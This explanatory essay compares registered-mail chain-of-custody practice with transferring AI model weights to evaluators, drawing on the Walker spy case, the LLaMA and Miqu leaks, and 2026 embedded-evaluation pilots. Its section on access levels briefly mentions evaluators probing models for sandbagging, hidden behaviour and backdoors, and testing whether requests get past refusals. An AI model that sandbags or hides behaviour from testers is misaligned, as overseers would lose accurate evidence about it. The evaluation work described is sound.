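# Custody records and signed receipts for transferring AI model weights

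## Registered mail and the handover of model weights

A custody record lists, in order, the people who have held an item, with the time of each transfer and the names of the giver and the receiver. Police forces keep such records for evidence, and postal services keep them for registered mail. Developers of AI models may need them too. When an outside organisation tests a model on its own machines, the developer has to hand over a copy of the model's weights, a set of files that anyone with suitable hardware can run. The developer may later have to establish who held that copy and when. It could use the method used for registered mail, which is to update the record at every handoff, take a signed receipt from each recipient, and open the full record only when somebody makes a claim.

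### Weights, parties and some cryptography

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large language model has billions or trillions of them, and together with the model's code they are enough to run it. Training changes the weights continually, so developers save versions along the way, called checkpoints. A frozen checkpoint is one that nobody changes any more. It consists of the weights and accompanying files, such as the vocabulary file that maps text to numbers. Testers want a frozen checkpoint because their results hold only for the version they tested.

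The developer is the organisation that trained the model and first holds its weights. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the model or audits the developer's claims about it. A government tester is a public body that tests models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A handoff is the moment when responsibility for the weights passes from one named holder to another. The data may arrive at a different time.

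A hash is a short value that software computes from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file holds one page or a terabyte. The same file always gives the same hash, any change to the file in practice gives a different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. Two people can therefore check that they hold identical files by reading the 64 characters to each other. Hashing a file doesn't hide its contents or prevent anyone from copying it.

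A digital signature on a message serves roughly the same purpose as an ink signature on a form. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that message and no other. The check shows only that somebody used the private key, so it points to a particular person only if that person kept the key secret.

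Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can restore it. Weights in their ordinary, runnable form are called plaintext weights. Encrypted weights are of little use to a thief unless the thief also has the key, which can restore them to plaintext.

### A registered letter, from counter to addressee

The US Postal Service (USPS) has a staff manual of nearly 80 pages just for registered mail, *Handbook DM-901, Registered Mail* (2016). The current rules for customers are in *503 Extra Services* (2026), a chapter of USPS's general mailing manual.

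The sender of a registered letter must hand it to a postal employee, not drop it in a street letterbox. The letter counts as registered only once the employee has accepted it and issued a receipt. Rural customers may leave the letter and payment in their own mailbox for the carrier, but USPS takes no responsibility until the carrier writes a receipt. The sender must seal the envelope beforehand without help from postal staff. Staff must refuse plastic and self-sealing envelopes, as well as any that appear to have been opened and resealed. Any tape must absorb ink and show tampering if removed. The clerk then stamps the date in red across the points where the flaps cross, which makes it harder to open the envelope unnoticed.

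A red label on the registered letter carries its identifying number, typically the letters RR, nine digits and a country code. The clerk enters that number on the receipt, PS Form 3806, gives the original to the sender and files the duplicate in numerical order. Every later record and inquiry refers to the number. The sender declares the full value of the contents, which determines the fee, so staff further along the route can tell from the postage on the envelope whether the letter is valuable. Cash, precious metals and anything worth more than a locally chosen threshold of at least $1,000 go into a safe, a vault or a separate cage.

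Between transfers, the letter stays locked in a drawer, cabinet or safe that only one person can open. USPS's staff poster *Registered Mail Security* (2005) reduces much of this to a rule that one employee carries the key and shares it with nobody.

Transfers of registered mail normally happen hand to hand and are recorded on PS Form 3854, the Manifold Registry Dispatch Book. The giver lists each item by number. The receiver checks every item against the list, looks for damage, writes down the total, signs all copies and enters the time. Both people stay until the receiver has finished. When mail leaves the building, the form usually has three copies. The dispatching office keeps one, the person carrying the mail keeps another, and the original goes to the destination. Anyone who wanted to falsify an entry afterwards would need access to copies in several places.

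A receiver who notices a torn pouch or a wrong seal number must write it on the form. If the form mentions no damage, USPS assumes the item was in good condition at the handoff and attributes any damage found later to the person accountable for the item at that time, who may be liable. The receiver therefore has a selfish reason to inspect the item carefully before signing.

Drivers and platform staff usually don't sign for individual letters. The dispatching clerk lists the letters on a contents bill, locks the bill into a pouch with them, and writes a separate dispatch bill that identifies the pouch by its lock or seal number. The driver signs for the pouch. Only registry staff may open it, and at the other end they check the lock number, empty the pouch, turn it inside out and compare each letter with the contents bill. If a listed letter is missing, the clerk writes "Not Received" beside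 its number and telephones the dispatching office. If a whole pouch is missing, the clerk also calls the Postal Inspection Service, the agency's own investigators. An investigator tracing one letter therefore has to match contents bills, which give letter numbers, with dispatch bills, which give pouch numbers.

For final delivery, the carrier signs for the letter on PS Form 3867, and the addressee signs a delivery receipt, PS Form 3849, after showing identification if the carrier does not know them. The addressee may look at the envelope and the sender's name before deciding whether to accept the letter. The Postal Service's responsibility ends when the letter is properly delivered.

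The handbook also allows some gaps in this chain. At a small post office with nobody on duty, a driver may leave the pouch in the vestibule, preferably in a locked container, and the first authorised employee to arrive checks it and signs. Where individual responsibility would cost too much, a manager may agree in writing to make a group of employees jointly responsible for everything in the registry section. The sign-in sheet then shows who was in the room, but no record shows who handled a given letter.

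### What the sender sees

USPS gives the sender a mailing receipt and, on request, electronic confirmation of delivery or attempted delivery. The sender can look this up online or by telephone with the article number, or ask for a proof-of-delivery letter, which includes a signature when one is available. For a fee paid at mailing, the sender can also get a return receipt showing the recipient, the date and the actual delivery address. These records cover mailing and delivery but do not include the dispatch bills, which USPS instructs staff to file daily and keep in a secure area for two years, together with the sign-in sheets and the records of the valuables cage.

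People usually have reason to open those files only when something has gone wrong. Only the sender may file an inquiry about a letter with no declared value, and only once 15 days have passed since mailing. USPS still had this rule in July 2026, although its customer guide from that February, *Domestic Claims* (2026), dropped the previous guide's section on such inquiries.

USPS's *609 Filing Indemnity Claims for Loss or Damage* (2026) sets out the rules for claims on insured letters. If a letter is lost, either the sender or the addressee may file a claim between 15 and 60 days after mailing. The claimant must have the original mailing receipt and prove what the contents were worth. An accounting office decides the claim. If it denies the claim, the claimant has 30 days to appeal and, if the denial stands, another 30 to ask for a final review. The indemnity covers the actual value of the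 contents at the time of mailing, up to $50,000. It does not cover consequential loss or a loss that occurs after the addressee has signed for the letter.

Under the published rules for US registered mail, a customer who files a claim gets a decision and, if the claim succeeds, a payment. The rules do not list the bills among the things a claimant receives, although people often say that customers can see the custody record only by filing a claim. In practice, a claim gives the Postal Service a reason to read its own record. A developer who suspects a leak would need the entries far more than a payment. For model weights, a claim therefore has to be a formal request to open the custody record after a suspected loss or leak, and the scheme has to fix in advance who may read it.

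These practices differ between countries. For example, Canada Post provides the delivery date and a copy of the signature with its registered service. The chain of custody can also end at a border. Under USPS's *752 Registered Mail*, a letter registered by a foreign post travels inside the United States as First-Class Mail, with a signature at delivery. If the letter goes missing after being assigned for delivery and the sender inquires, the local office first asks the addressee whether it arrived.

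### Certified mail

Certified mail looks much like registered mail to the customer. The sender can get a postmarked receipt, the recipient signs, and USPS keeps the signature. But USPS handles a certified letter as ordinary mail in transit, with no formal chain of custody. Employees don't list it in a dispatch book or sign for it when they pass it to one another. The sender may put it in a street letterbox, and USPS keeps no record of its mailing. The service doesn't include insurance.

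Certified mail is enough for many purposes. A landlord or insurer who has to show that a notice reached someone needs proof of delivery, not a record of everyone who handled the letter. The difference matters when a letter does not arrive. An investigator tracing registered mail can find the last good signature and start with the person who gave it, but certified mail offers no particular starting point. A developer who sends an evaluator a download link and gets back an email confirming arrival has a record of the certified kind, however carefully both sides file the email.

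### A one-terabyte checkpoint by registered post

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a frozen checkpoint with one trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes), which the developer has split into 250 files of four gigabytes each. The developer passes the checkpoint to an evaluator, and three weeks later the evaluator passes it to a government tester.

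An exact copy of the postal procedure needs equivalents of the sealed letter and the post office. In this example, the files travel on a drive in a sealed case, and a courier firm keeps records as a post office would. The recipients collect the case at the firm's counter. The custody record might look like this, with invented dates and numbers.

| Time | Item | Given by | Received by | Who sees the entry routinely |
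|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June, 09:10 | Case 001, seals good | Developer's release engineer | Courier's clerk | Developer (mailing receipt), courier |
| 1 June, 11:30 | Pouch, lock 4417 | Courier's clerk | Driver | Courier |
| 1 June, 16:05 | Pouch, lock 4417 | Driver | Clerk at destination | Courier |
| 2 June, 10:20 | Case 001, seals good | Clerk at destination | Evaluator's test lead | Developer (delivery confirmation), courier |
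| 2 to 23 June | No entries | | | |
| 23 June, 09:00 | Case 002, seals good | Evaluator's test lead | Courier's clerk | Evaluator (mailing receipt), courier |
| 23 June, 12:15 | Pouch, lock 4423 | Courier's clerk | Driver | Courier |
| 23 June, 17:40 | Pouch, lock 4423 | Driver | Clerk at destination | Courier |
| 24 June, 09:45 | Case 002, seals good | Clerk at destination | Government tester's custodian | Evaluator (delivery confirmation), courier |

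The table contains two custody records. The courier's responsibility ends when the evaluator receives the drive, and when the evaluator sends it on, it becomes a new sender with a new item number. Nothing connects case 002 with case 001. The developer sees no entry for the second journey and might not know it took place. A scheme for weights would have to keep one item number across both journeys, treat the evaluator as an intermediate holder, and entitle the developer to notice of every handoff. The rest of the example assumes these changes.

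The empty row matters more than the filled ones because it covers the three weeks when the evaluator has the drive open and the weights on its own machines. The postal method has no form for this period, since a post office has no need to track what people do with their letters. Most of the signatures cover the day or so of transport on each journey, when the drive is in a sealed case inside a locked pouch.

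The entries also leave out the 250 files. Postal staff identify a wrapper by its number and vouch for its condition. They may ask the sender what is inside, but they do not count the contents. A courier's clerk following the same rules would sign for case 001 in good faith even if its drive were blank or held last month's checkpoint. A list of the files and their hashes would tie the signature to the contents, but the postal forms have no column for such a list.

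If the first case had been lost in transit, the developer could have filed a claim from 16 June to 31 July, and the pouch entries would have narrowed the search to one clerk or one driver. Compensation might still have been disappointing, since USPS excludes many things, including software on lost or damaged computers. But the test lead signed for the case on 2 June, and USPS counts an article as lost only if nobody has received it and it has not come back to the sender. Every line of the table would also still be true if someone at the evaluator had copied all 250 files on 10 June.

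## Where postal custody fails for files that can be copied

Registered mail relies on seven facts about letters that are too obvious for a postal manual to mention. None of them is fully true of plaintext weights, so the record does not show the copy made on 10 June.

| Assumption | What it does for the post office | Does it hold for plaintext weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The item is in one place at a time | One signature accounts for the whole item | Fails |
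| Handing it over ends possession | A signature clears the giver | Fails |
| A seal shows whether someone opened it | Staff can vouch for contents they never see | Partly holds |
| Someone notices a loss because the item does not arrive | The next clerk or the addressee raises the alarm | Fails |
| All carriers answer to one organisation | One investigator can read every form and question every employee | Partly holds |
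| The sender can declare a value and insure it | A payment settles the matter | Partly holds |
| The duty of care ends at delivery | The record can stop there | Fails |

### From letters to files

A letter is a single object, so a driver who hands it to a clerk no longer has it. Each signature therefore shows who has the letter and that the previous holder doesn't. But when a developer sends a checkpoint, it creates a second set of files on another machine and keeps the first. By the evening of 24 June in the example, the developer, the evaluator and the government tester may each have a complete set, although only the tester is named in the last line of the record. The evaluator may have deleted its files after sending the drive on, but the tester's signature isn't evidence of that. The drive does change hands like a letter, but the concern is who has the files.

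A seal works because opening it damages it. A thief can sometimes reseal an envelope well enough to fool a clerk, but can't in practice alter a file without changing its hash, so a hash is better than a seal at revealing alteration. A hash can't reveal that someone has read the file, because reading doesn't change the file. The seal on the drive's case gives some evidence about reading, but only until the evaluator breaks it, which it must do before testing.

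When a letter is lost, the person expecting it raises the alarm. The evaluator's test lead would likewise call by lunchtime if the drive went missing. But if someone copied the drive in transit, it would still arrive on time with all 250 files, and the test lead would sign for it without knowing it had been copied.

Postal clerks, drivers and carriers work for one employer, whose inspectors can question any of them. In a transfer of model weights, the developer, courier, evaluator and government tester have separate managers and lawyers, and may be in different countries. Contracts can partly make up for this. For example, an evaluator can agree to keep certain logs and open them to investigators when someone makes a claim. A government body is much less likely to let a private company's investigators go through its offices, so investigators can examine only what each party has agreed to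 show them.

Insurance suits letters because a sender who loses one loses its contents. A developer whose weights leak still has the weights but loses exclusive control of them, and other people may be harmed by what strangers do with the model. In postal terms, nearly all of this is consequential loss, which USPS does not cover. A contract could set a sum for the commercial damage, and the prospect of paying it might make an evaluator more careful, but the payment wouldn't recover the leaked copies.

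The duty of postal custody ends at delivery. This is where the postal method is furthest from what a developer needs, because the weights aren't in usable form on machines outside the developer's control until after delivery.

### Two histories with the same record

Suppose that someone at the evaluator copied the files on 10 June and told nobody. Let H be everything that happened to the checkpoint in a June without the copy, and H′ the same month with it. The custody record, R, contains only the events that somebody reported, so it is what remains of the full history after one strikes out everything else. The copy is the only difference between H and H′, and nobody reported it. Hence

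R(H′) = R(H)

Any check that uses only the record must give the same result in both cases. Extra signatures or tamper-proof storage would not help, because every entry is true in both cases.

The same point in terms of probability shows how much an investigator can learn from a clean record:

odds of a copy after reading the record = odds before × P(this record, if there was a copy) / P(this record, if there was none)

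If the copier's paperwork is as good as an honest person's, the fraction equals 1. An investigator who thought there was a 2% chance of a secret copy before reading the record should still think so afterward. In practice the fraction may differ a little from 1, because people who steal may also be sloppy about forms, or may have to sign out a key at an odd hour to get at the machine. These clues are useful, but a careful thief can avoid leaving them.

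Stealing a letter affects the next entry in the custody record. The letter is missing at the next handoff, so either the receiver writes "Not Received" or somebody signs a false statement, and an investigator can look for both. Copying a file has no such effect. A developer who wants to tell H from H′ needs evidence that doesn't depend on the copier's honesty, such as records from a network that limits and measures outgoing data, or a hidden mark in each recipient's copy.

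Copying is also fast. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a link of 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) per second can carry the whole checkpoint in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Slow disks and network overhead would add some time, and at a tenth of the speed the copy would take about two and a quarter hours. The evaluator in the example has the weights from 10:20 on 2 June until 09:00 on 23 June, long enough to copy them more than 2,200 times at full speed. The evaluator could also copy them onto a second drive in the same room without using the network. After any of these copies, all 250 files would have the same hashes as before, and every receipt would still be correct.

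### Key lists and John Walker

Long before language models existed, the US military had to account for valuable information that could be copied. In the 1960s, the Navy's encryption machines took their settings from key lists and cards, which it issued in advance. Anyone with the right machine and a given day's settings could read that day's messages. The messages' secrecy depended mostly on the lists. When North Korea captured the spy ship USS *Pueblo* in January 1968, it also captured a KW-7, the most widely used of the machines. According to the US Naval Institute, the services had always assumed that the Soviets couldn't use a captured machine to read their messages without the key lists.

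The military still controls this material with an accounting system. The US Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) covers its issue, handling and disposal. When one Navy watch relieves another, the incoming supervisor and a witness go through an inventory that lists each item by title, edition and any accounting number. They check opened packages of keys page by page, and both sign. They have to report any discrepancy at once. These checks would reveal a missing page at the next change of watch, but they would not reveal that someone had photographed a page.

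John Walker's jobs as a Navy radioman and later a communications officer gave him regular access to key lists. In October 1967, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), he photocopied the following month's settings for the KL-47 encryption machine at the Atlantic submarine force's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. He put the copy in his pocket and took it to the Soviet embassy in Washington the next day. Soviet intelligence later gave him a miniature camera. He used his status as an armed forces courier to carry papers from headquarters to his quarters, where he photographed them. He also forged papers showing that his security clearance was up to date.

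Before retiring in 1976, Walker recruited another radioman, Jerry Whitworth, who later served on the supply ship *Niagara Falls* in a post Walker had once held. A Naval Investigative Service account published by NCISA History (2019) describes Whitworth as a model sailor with the highest ratings. Two to four times a year, Whitworth passed Walker 25 to 50 rolls of film. The ring compromised at least a million messages.

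The spying came to light through Walker's former wife, Barbara, and not through the Navy's accounts. She had known about it since its first year or so, and she told the FBI in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her thought that drink and resentment might explain her story, and the report was filed with no follow-up. A supervisor found it a month later during a routine check of inactive cases. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, nearly 18 years after his visit to the embassy. An inventory on any day of that period would have accounted for the lists that he copied and left in place.

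In a 2005 master's thesis, Laura Heath, a US Army major, studied the Navy's broadcasts to its ships, one of the systems that Walker compromised. Whitecaps' *Masters thesis analysis of spy case* (2005) quotes her conclusion that the audits were "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying of classified materials". She also blamed the number of people with access and the division of responsibility among many organisations, which left gaps between them. Several former Navy radio staff, commenting on a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2005), objected that Heath had confused the machine used for the broadcasts with another one, though one pointed out that Walker had sold the keys for the correct machine too. The mistake doesn't affect her point about audits, because no count of originals can detect copying.

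Soviet ships kept turning up in the right place to watch American exercises, and from the early 1970s Richard Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, privately wondered whether the Soviets were reading the Navy's messages, but he had no proof. A comparison of Walker with wartime codebreaking, published by the US Naval Institute, argues that officials blamed careless talk and predictable ship movements partly because they trusted the procedures for handling keys. If that is right, the inventory records did some harm, because people took a complete inventory as evidence that the keys were secret when it showed only that the paper was still there.

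The Navy responded by making it harder for anyone to be alone with the keys. One of Schneier's commenters, a retired Navy cryptologist, recalled that after Walker's arrest the material sat in a safe inside another safe, and separate groups of people knew the two combinations. He remembered it as a scheduling nightmare. But anyone who wanted to copy the keys now needed an accomplice or an inattentive colleague, which another signature on an inventory would not have required.

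A signed statement that someone has deleted a set of weights can be false even if it has every required signature. This happened with a destruction report for key cards in July 1984. Michael Tobias, a radioman on the landing ship USS *Peoria*, kept some cards that he was supposed to shred, and a second radioman signed the report for 12 cards without watching anyone destroy them. The false report had all the signatures it needed. The theft came out because Tobias and a friend telephoned the US Secret Service and offered to sell the cards back. Investigators recovered nine, and NCISA History's account mentions two more that they never found.

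### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023, Meta let outside researchers download the weights of its large language model LLaMA, approving applicants case by case. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that Meta shared such models so that researchers could help evaluate them, so the case is a fairly close parallel to a developer sending weights to evaluators. On 3 March, about a week after the first requests for access, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link was a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so no single company could withdraw the files.

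That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risk of releasing the model. They feared misuses including spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and a refund to Meta would not have remedied any of these.

Meta learned of the leak because the person responsible published the files. Signed receipts would have given Meta a list of approved researchers who had all received the same model in the same few days. The leaker could have been any of them, or someone who had broken into one of their computers. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in the files a unique identifier that Meta used to trace leaks. If so, the identifier could have distinguished one legitimate recipient's copy from another's, which a receipt could not.

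*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classifies the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure. This describes Meta's part in it well enough, but whoever made the torrent presumably did so on purpose. Meta delivered the weights as planned to someone who then broke the terms.

The other well-known case began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the model matched or beat the best open model from the French developer Mistral in most early tests by users. After a few days of speculation about where the model had come from, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed "an over-enthusiastic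 employee" of a customer with early access.

A receipt from that customer would have shown that the customer had the model. It probably wouldn't have identified the employee who leaked it, since the person who signs for a delivery is seldom the only one who uses it. The early-access customers would have made a much shorter list of suspects than Meta's, and Mistral might have found the source by asking around. Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, which may be how Mistral recognised it.

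Miqu shows another problem with hashes. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that someone had stored its numbers with fewer bits so that it would run on cheaper hardware. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that another user had already released an "unquantized" version while people were still guessing at the model's origin. Each conversion writes new files with new hashes, so if a customer receives weights in one format and leaks them in another, no hash of the leaked files will match the receipt, even though the model behaves almost identically. Quantising also makes theft quicker. At four bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter checkpoint shrinks to half a terabyte, and copying it takes 400 seconds instead of 800.

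Hurel and her colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, illustrate their categories of risk with real incidents. Their 2025 examples include the theft of login tokens from a software supplier and the suspected use of one company's model outputs to train another's model. None of the 2025 examples is a leak of weights through an outside evaluator, and they give no examples from 2026. This is only mildly reassuring because, as they point out, disclosure of incidents remains limited and no comprehensive reporting system exists. The leaks of LLaMA and Miqu became public because the leakers wanted everyone to have the models. A spy or a competitor would want to keep the weights from others, and Walker's case suggests how long such a person might go unnoticed.

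### Why keep records at all

The best argument for custody records is that people take more care of things they have signed for. Sensitive files are often put at risk without a thief being involved. Hurel and her colleagues mention a contractor to Anthropic that left a folder of instructions for improving the company's models open to anyone with the link. There was no evidence of malicious use. A named person who expects to be asked about a folder has a reason to check its settings. They would also have a reason to lock the office where a drive is kept, or to keep track of a copy of the weights on a server that others have forgotten.

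How much a signature deters depends on how likely the failure is to be discovered. Someone who thinks about breaking a rule can weigh the benefit against the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. Carelessness with a drive often ends in an obvious loss, so a signature that attaches a name to the drive makes a penalty much more likely. Secret copying may never be discovered, so a signature adds very little deterrence. Walker, for example, worked for years in a system that used many signatures.

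Older US Defense Department rules use records to support other safeguards. Their chapter *Safeguarding* requires administrative controls where technical, physical and personnel measures are not enough to deter and detect unauthorised access. These controls may include records of access and reproduction. A reproduction log helps track authorised copies, but it will include an unauthorised copy only if the person copying records it or a machine does so automatically.

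Once a leak is known, the record does help narrow the search, and it prevents a recipient from plausibly denying that it ever had the checkpoint. If the developer can identify the leaked version and sent it to only one evaluator, it can rule out every outside organisation that received only other versions. If the weights in the example had appeared online on 15 June, the developer could also rule out the government tester, because its custodian did not sign for them until 24 June.

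Each later handoff of the weights adds a suspect without removing one. When a letter goes missing, everyone who handed it on before the last good signature is probably innocent. But if the weights appeared online in August, the suspects would include the evaluator, the government tester and anyone who had broken into their systems. They would also include the developer's own staff, most of whom never had to sign for the weights because they already had access.

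## Deciding whether the weights should leave the developer

Every recipient adds a possible source of a leak, so a developer should first decide whether the evaluator needs a copy of the weights. Outside evaluators have mostly sent questions to models running on the developer's machines. Some tests need deeper access, but a developer can provide nearly all of it without sending the files.

### From queries to full weights

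Queries are the shallowest form of access. The evaluator sends text to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and reads the reply. This is enough to find out whether the model will help plan a cyberattack, or whether a cleverly worded request gets past its refusals. The evaluator can learn more if the developer also offers a version without safety training, switches off the filters that screen requests and replies, and shows the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had API access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought.

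Rare behaviour is hard to find this way. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 replies. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 37%, of never seeing it. Someone who estimates a rate p from n replies has a relative standard error of

√((1 − p) / (pn))

so measuring this rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 replies.

Output probabilities can save most of that work. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the API returns these probabilities, the evaluator can multiply those of the tokens in the dangerous answer to get the chance of that exact wording from a single pass. The method suits multiple-choice tests best, because a free-text answer can be worded in many ways. Sharing the probabilities also carries a small risk for the developer.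 *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators may be able to use them to work out details of a model's architecture, such as its hidden dimensions (roughly, the width of its layers).

Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples the evaluator chooses. When a model refuses a request, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or has only learned to decline. If a short round of fine-tuning removes the refusals and good answers appear, the model probably had the ability all along. The developer can run this training on its own servers with the evaluator's data.

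Activations are the numbers that a model computes inside its layers as it processes text. Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise activation patterns associated with lying or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They can also alter the activations to see whether hidden behaviour appears. Gradients, which show how a small change to the weights would change the output, allow still more precise attacks. According to Charnock and colleagues, such methods can uncover dangerous behaviour that questioning misses, though the evidence comes from openly available models.

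With the full weights, an evaluator can do all of this with its own tools, without asking anyone, for as long as it keeps the files. The main advantage over deep access on the developer's servers is that the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer.

Charnock and colleagues sort the possibilities into three access levels, which also cover information and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What the evaluator can test |
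|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, versions without safety training, chain of thought, filters on or off | System prompt, list of safety measures, outline of the training data | Dangerous capabilities, obvious weaknesses |
| AL2 | Adds output probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning and filter responses | Adds a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | Rarer behaviour, abilities behind refusals, weak points in the filters |
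| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective and direct access to the filters | Adds full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | Hidden behaviour, backdoors, sandbagging |

They match the levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They read AL1 as the Code's minimum and AL2 as "clearly within reach" for leading developers. Testing lasts at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. Evaluators often get much less time. For example, the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

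The list for AL3 doesn't include a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work on site or through an API, so that the weights stay on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels but include reading the weights in AL3, so two organisations that agree on "AL3 access" may disagree about whether the developer will hand over a copy. Their contract should specify this separately. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers doesn't remove the risk completely, since someone with enough activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

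### How the RUSI taskforce rated the risks

Hurel and her colleagues based their ratings on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. In all, they drew on 39 people, including AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and policy experts, some of them from the leading developers. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project.

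The result is a matrix of access types against risks. A high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. A medium rating means that the access helps an attacker without being the main route, and a low rating means that it contributes only a little. These are the ratings for queries and for a model's internals, which include its weights and activations:

| Risk | Queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
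|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reconstruction of how the developer made it | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Bypass of its safety measures | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen login credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
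| Access that outlasts its authorised period | Medium | Not rated | High |

The taskforce concluded that changing internals is the riskiest kind of access overall. For a developer deciding whether to send out a copy, the column on reading them matters more, because tampering is most serious when someone alters the version customers will use, and an evaluator who fine-tunes its own test copy doesn't affect that version. The two risks rated high for reading, theft and accidental exposure, are the ones the developer faces when a copy is on someone else's disk.

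The ratings depend on the kind of access but not on where it takes place. Inspecting weights on a locked-down server at the developer gets the same rating as holding the files in the evaluator's own office, although the files are far easier to steal from the office. The ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and Hurel and her colleagues call them indicative. The taskforce left out access by government regulators, so its ratings may not apply to a government tester.

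### Five places to run the tests

In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator queries the model remotely and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The evaluator can work at AL1, or at AL2 if the developer adds the right functions to the API. The developer can normally see every query the evaluator sends.

A developer-hosted environment gives the evaluator deeper access. The evaluator logs in to a machine at the developer and can read activations or run its own analysis code there, but only approved results can leave. Building and supervising this environment takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues name staff time and security as the two main obstacles to wider access.

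Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. They can follow a model through training, read internal documents and question the engineers, which they couldn't do if they only had a finished checkpoint. They normally work on the company's equipment, so the company could monitor what they do.

An isolated machine at the evaluator has no network connection. The weights arrive encrypted and are decrypted only inside the machine, ideally in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area designed so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips might be enough for the trillion-parameter checkpoint. The chips have 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves about 128 gigabytes for everything besides the weights.

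In a plaintext transfer, the evaluator simply gets the files.

| Arrangement | Deepest level | Who can see the tests | Who could copy plaintext weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | AL2 | Developer and evaluator | Developer's staff |
| Developer-hosted environment | AL3 | Developer and evaluator | Developer's staff, or an evaluator who gets past the export controls |
| Embedded evaluators | AL3 | Developer and evaluator | Developer's staff, and embedded evaluators if their permissions allow it |
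| Isolated machine at the evaluator | AL3 | Evaluator | Developer's staff, or someone at the evaluator who defeats the machine's protections |
| Plaintext transfer | AL3 | Evaluator | Developer's staff and evaluator's staff |

An intruder who takes over the account of anyone in the last column has the same opportunity.

### Practice in late 2026

Developers have recently been letting evaluators work where the weights are held. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. Dmytro Syzov (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian-language report. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such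 as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and provides for a secure on-site environment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, with limits on what they may see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which the model learns from rewards) and will sample checkpoints from it.

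Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access (their term for AL3-style access to a model's internals) on any closed model. Goodfire's work may be the first exception, but it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks like contract work. He also argues that the programme as a whole falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

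Security is part of the case for embedding evaluators at the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, argues that evaluators inside a company can have deeper access under stronger security controls than outsiders. A developer already guards its own building and network, so an embedded team doesn't create a second site to protect.

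Government testing is harder to describe from public sources. Hurel and her colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its US counterpart tests models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both bodies access to several versions of their safety filters, along with details of known vulnerabilities. In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. This framework is also voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

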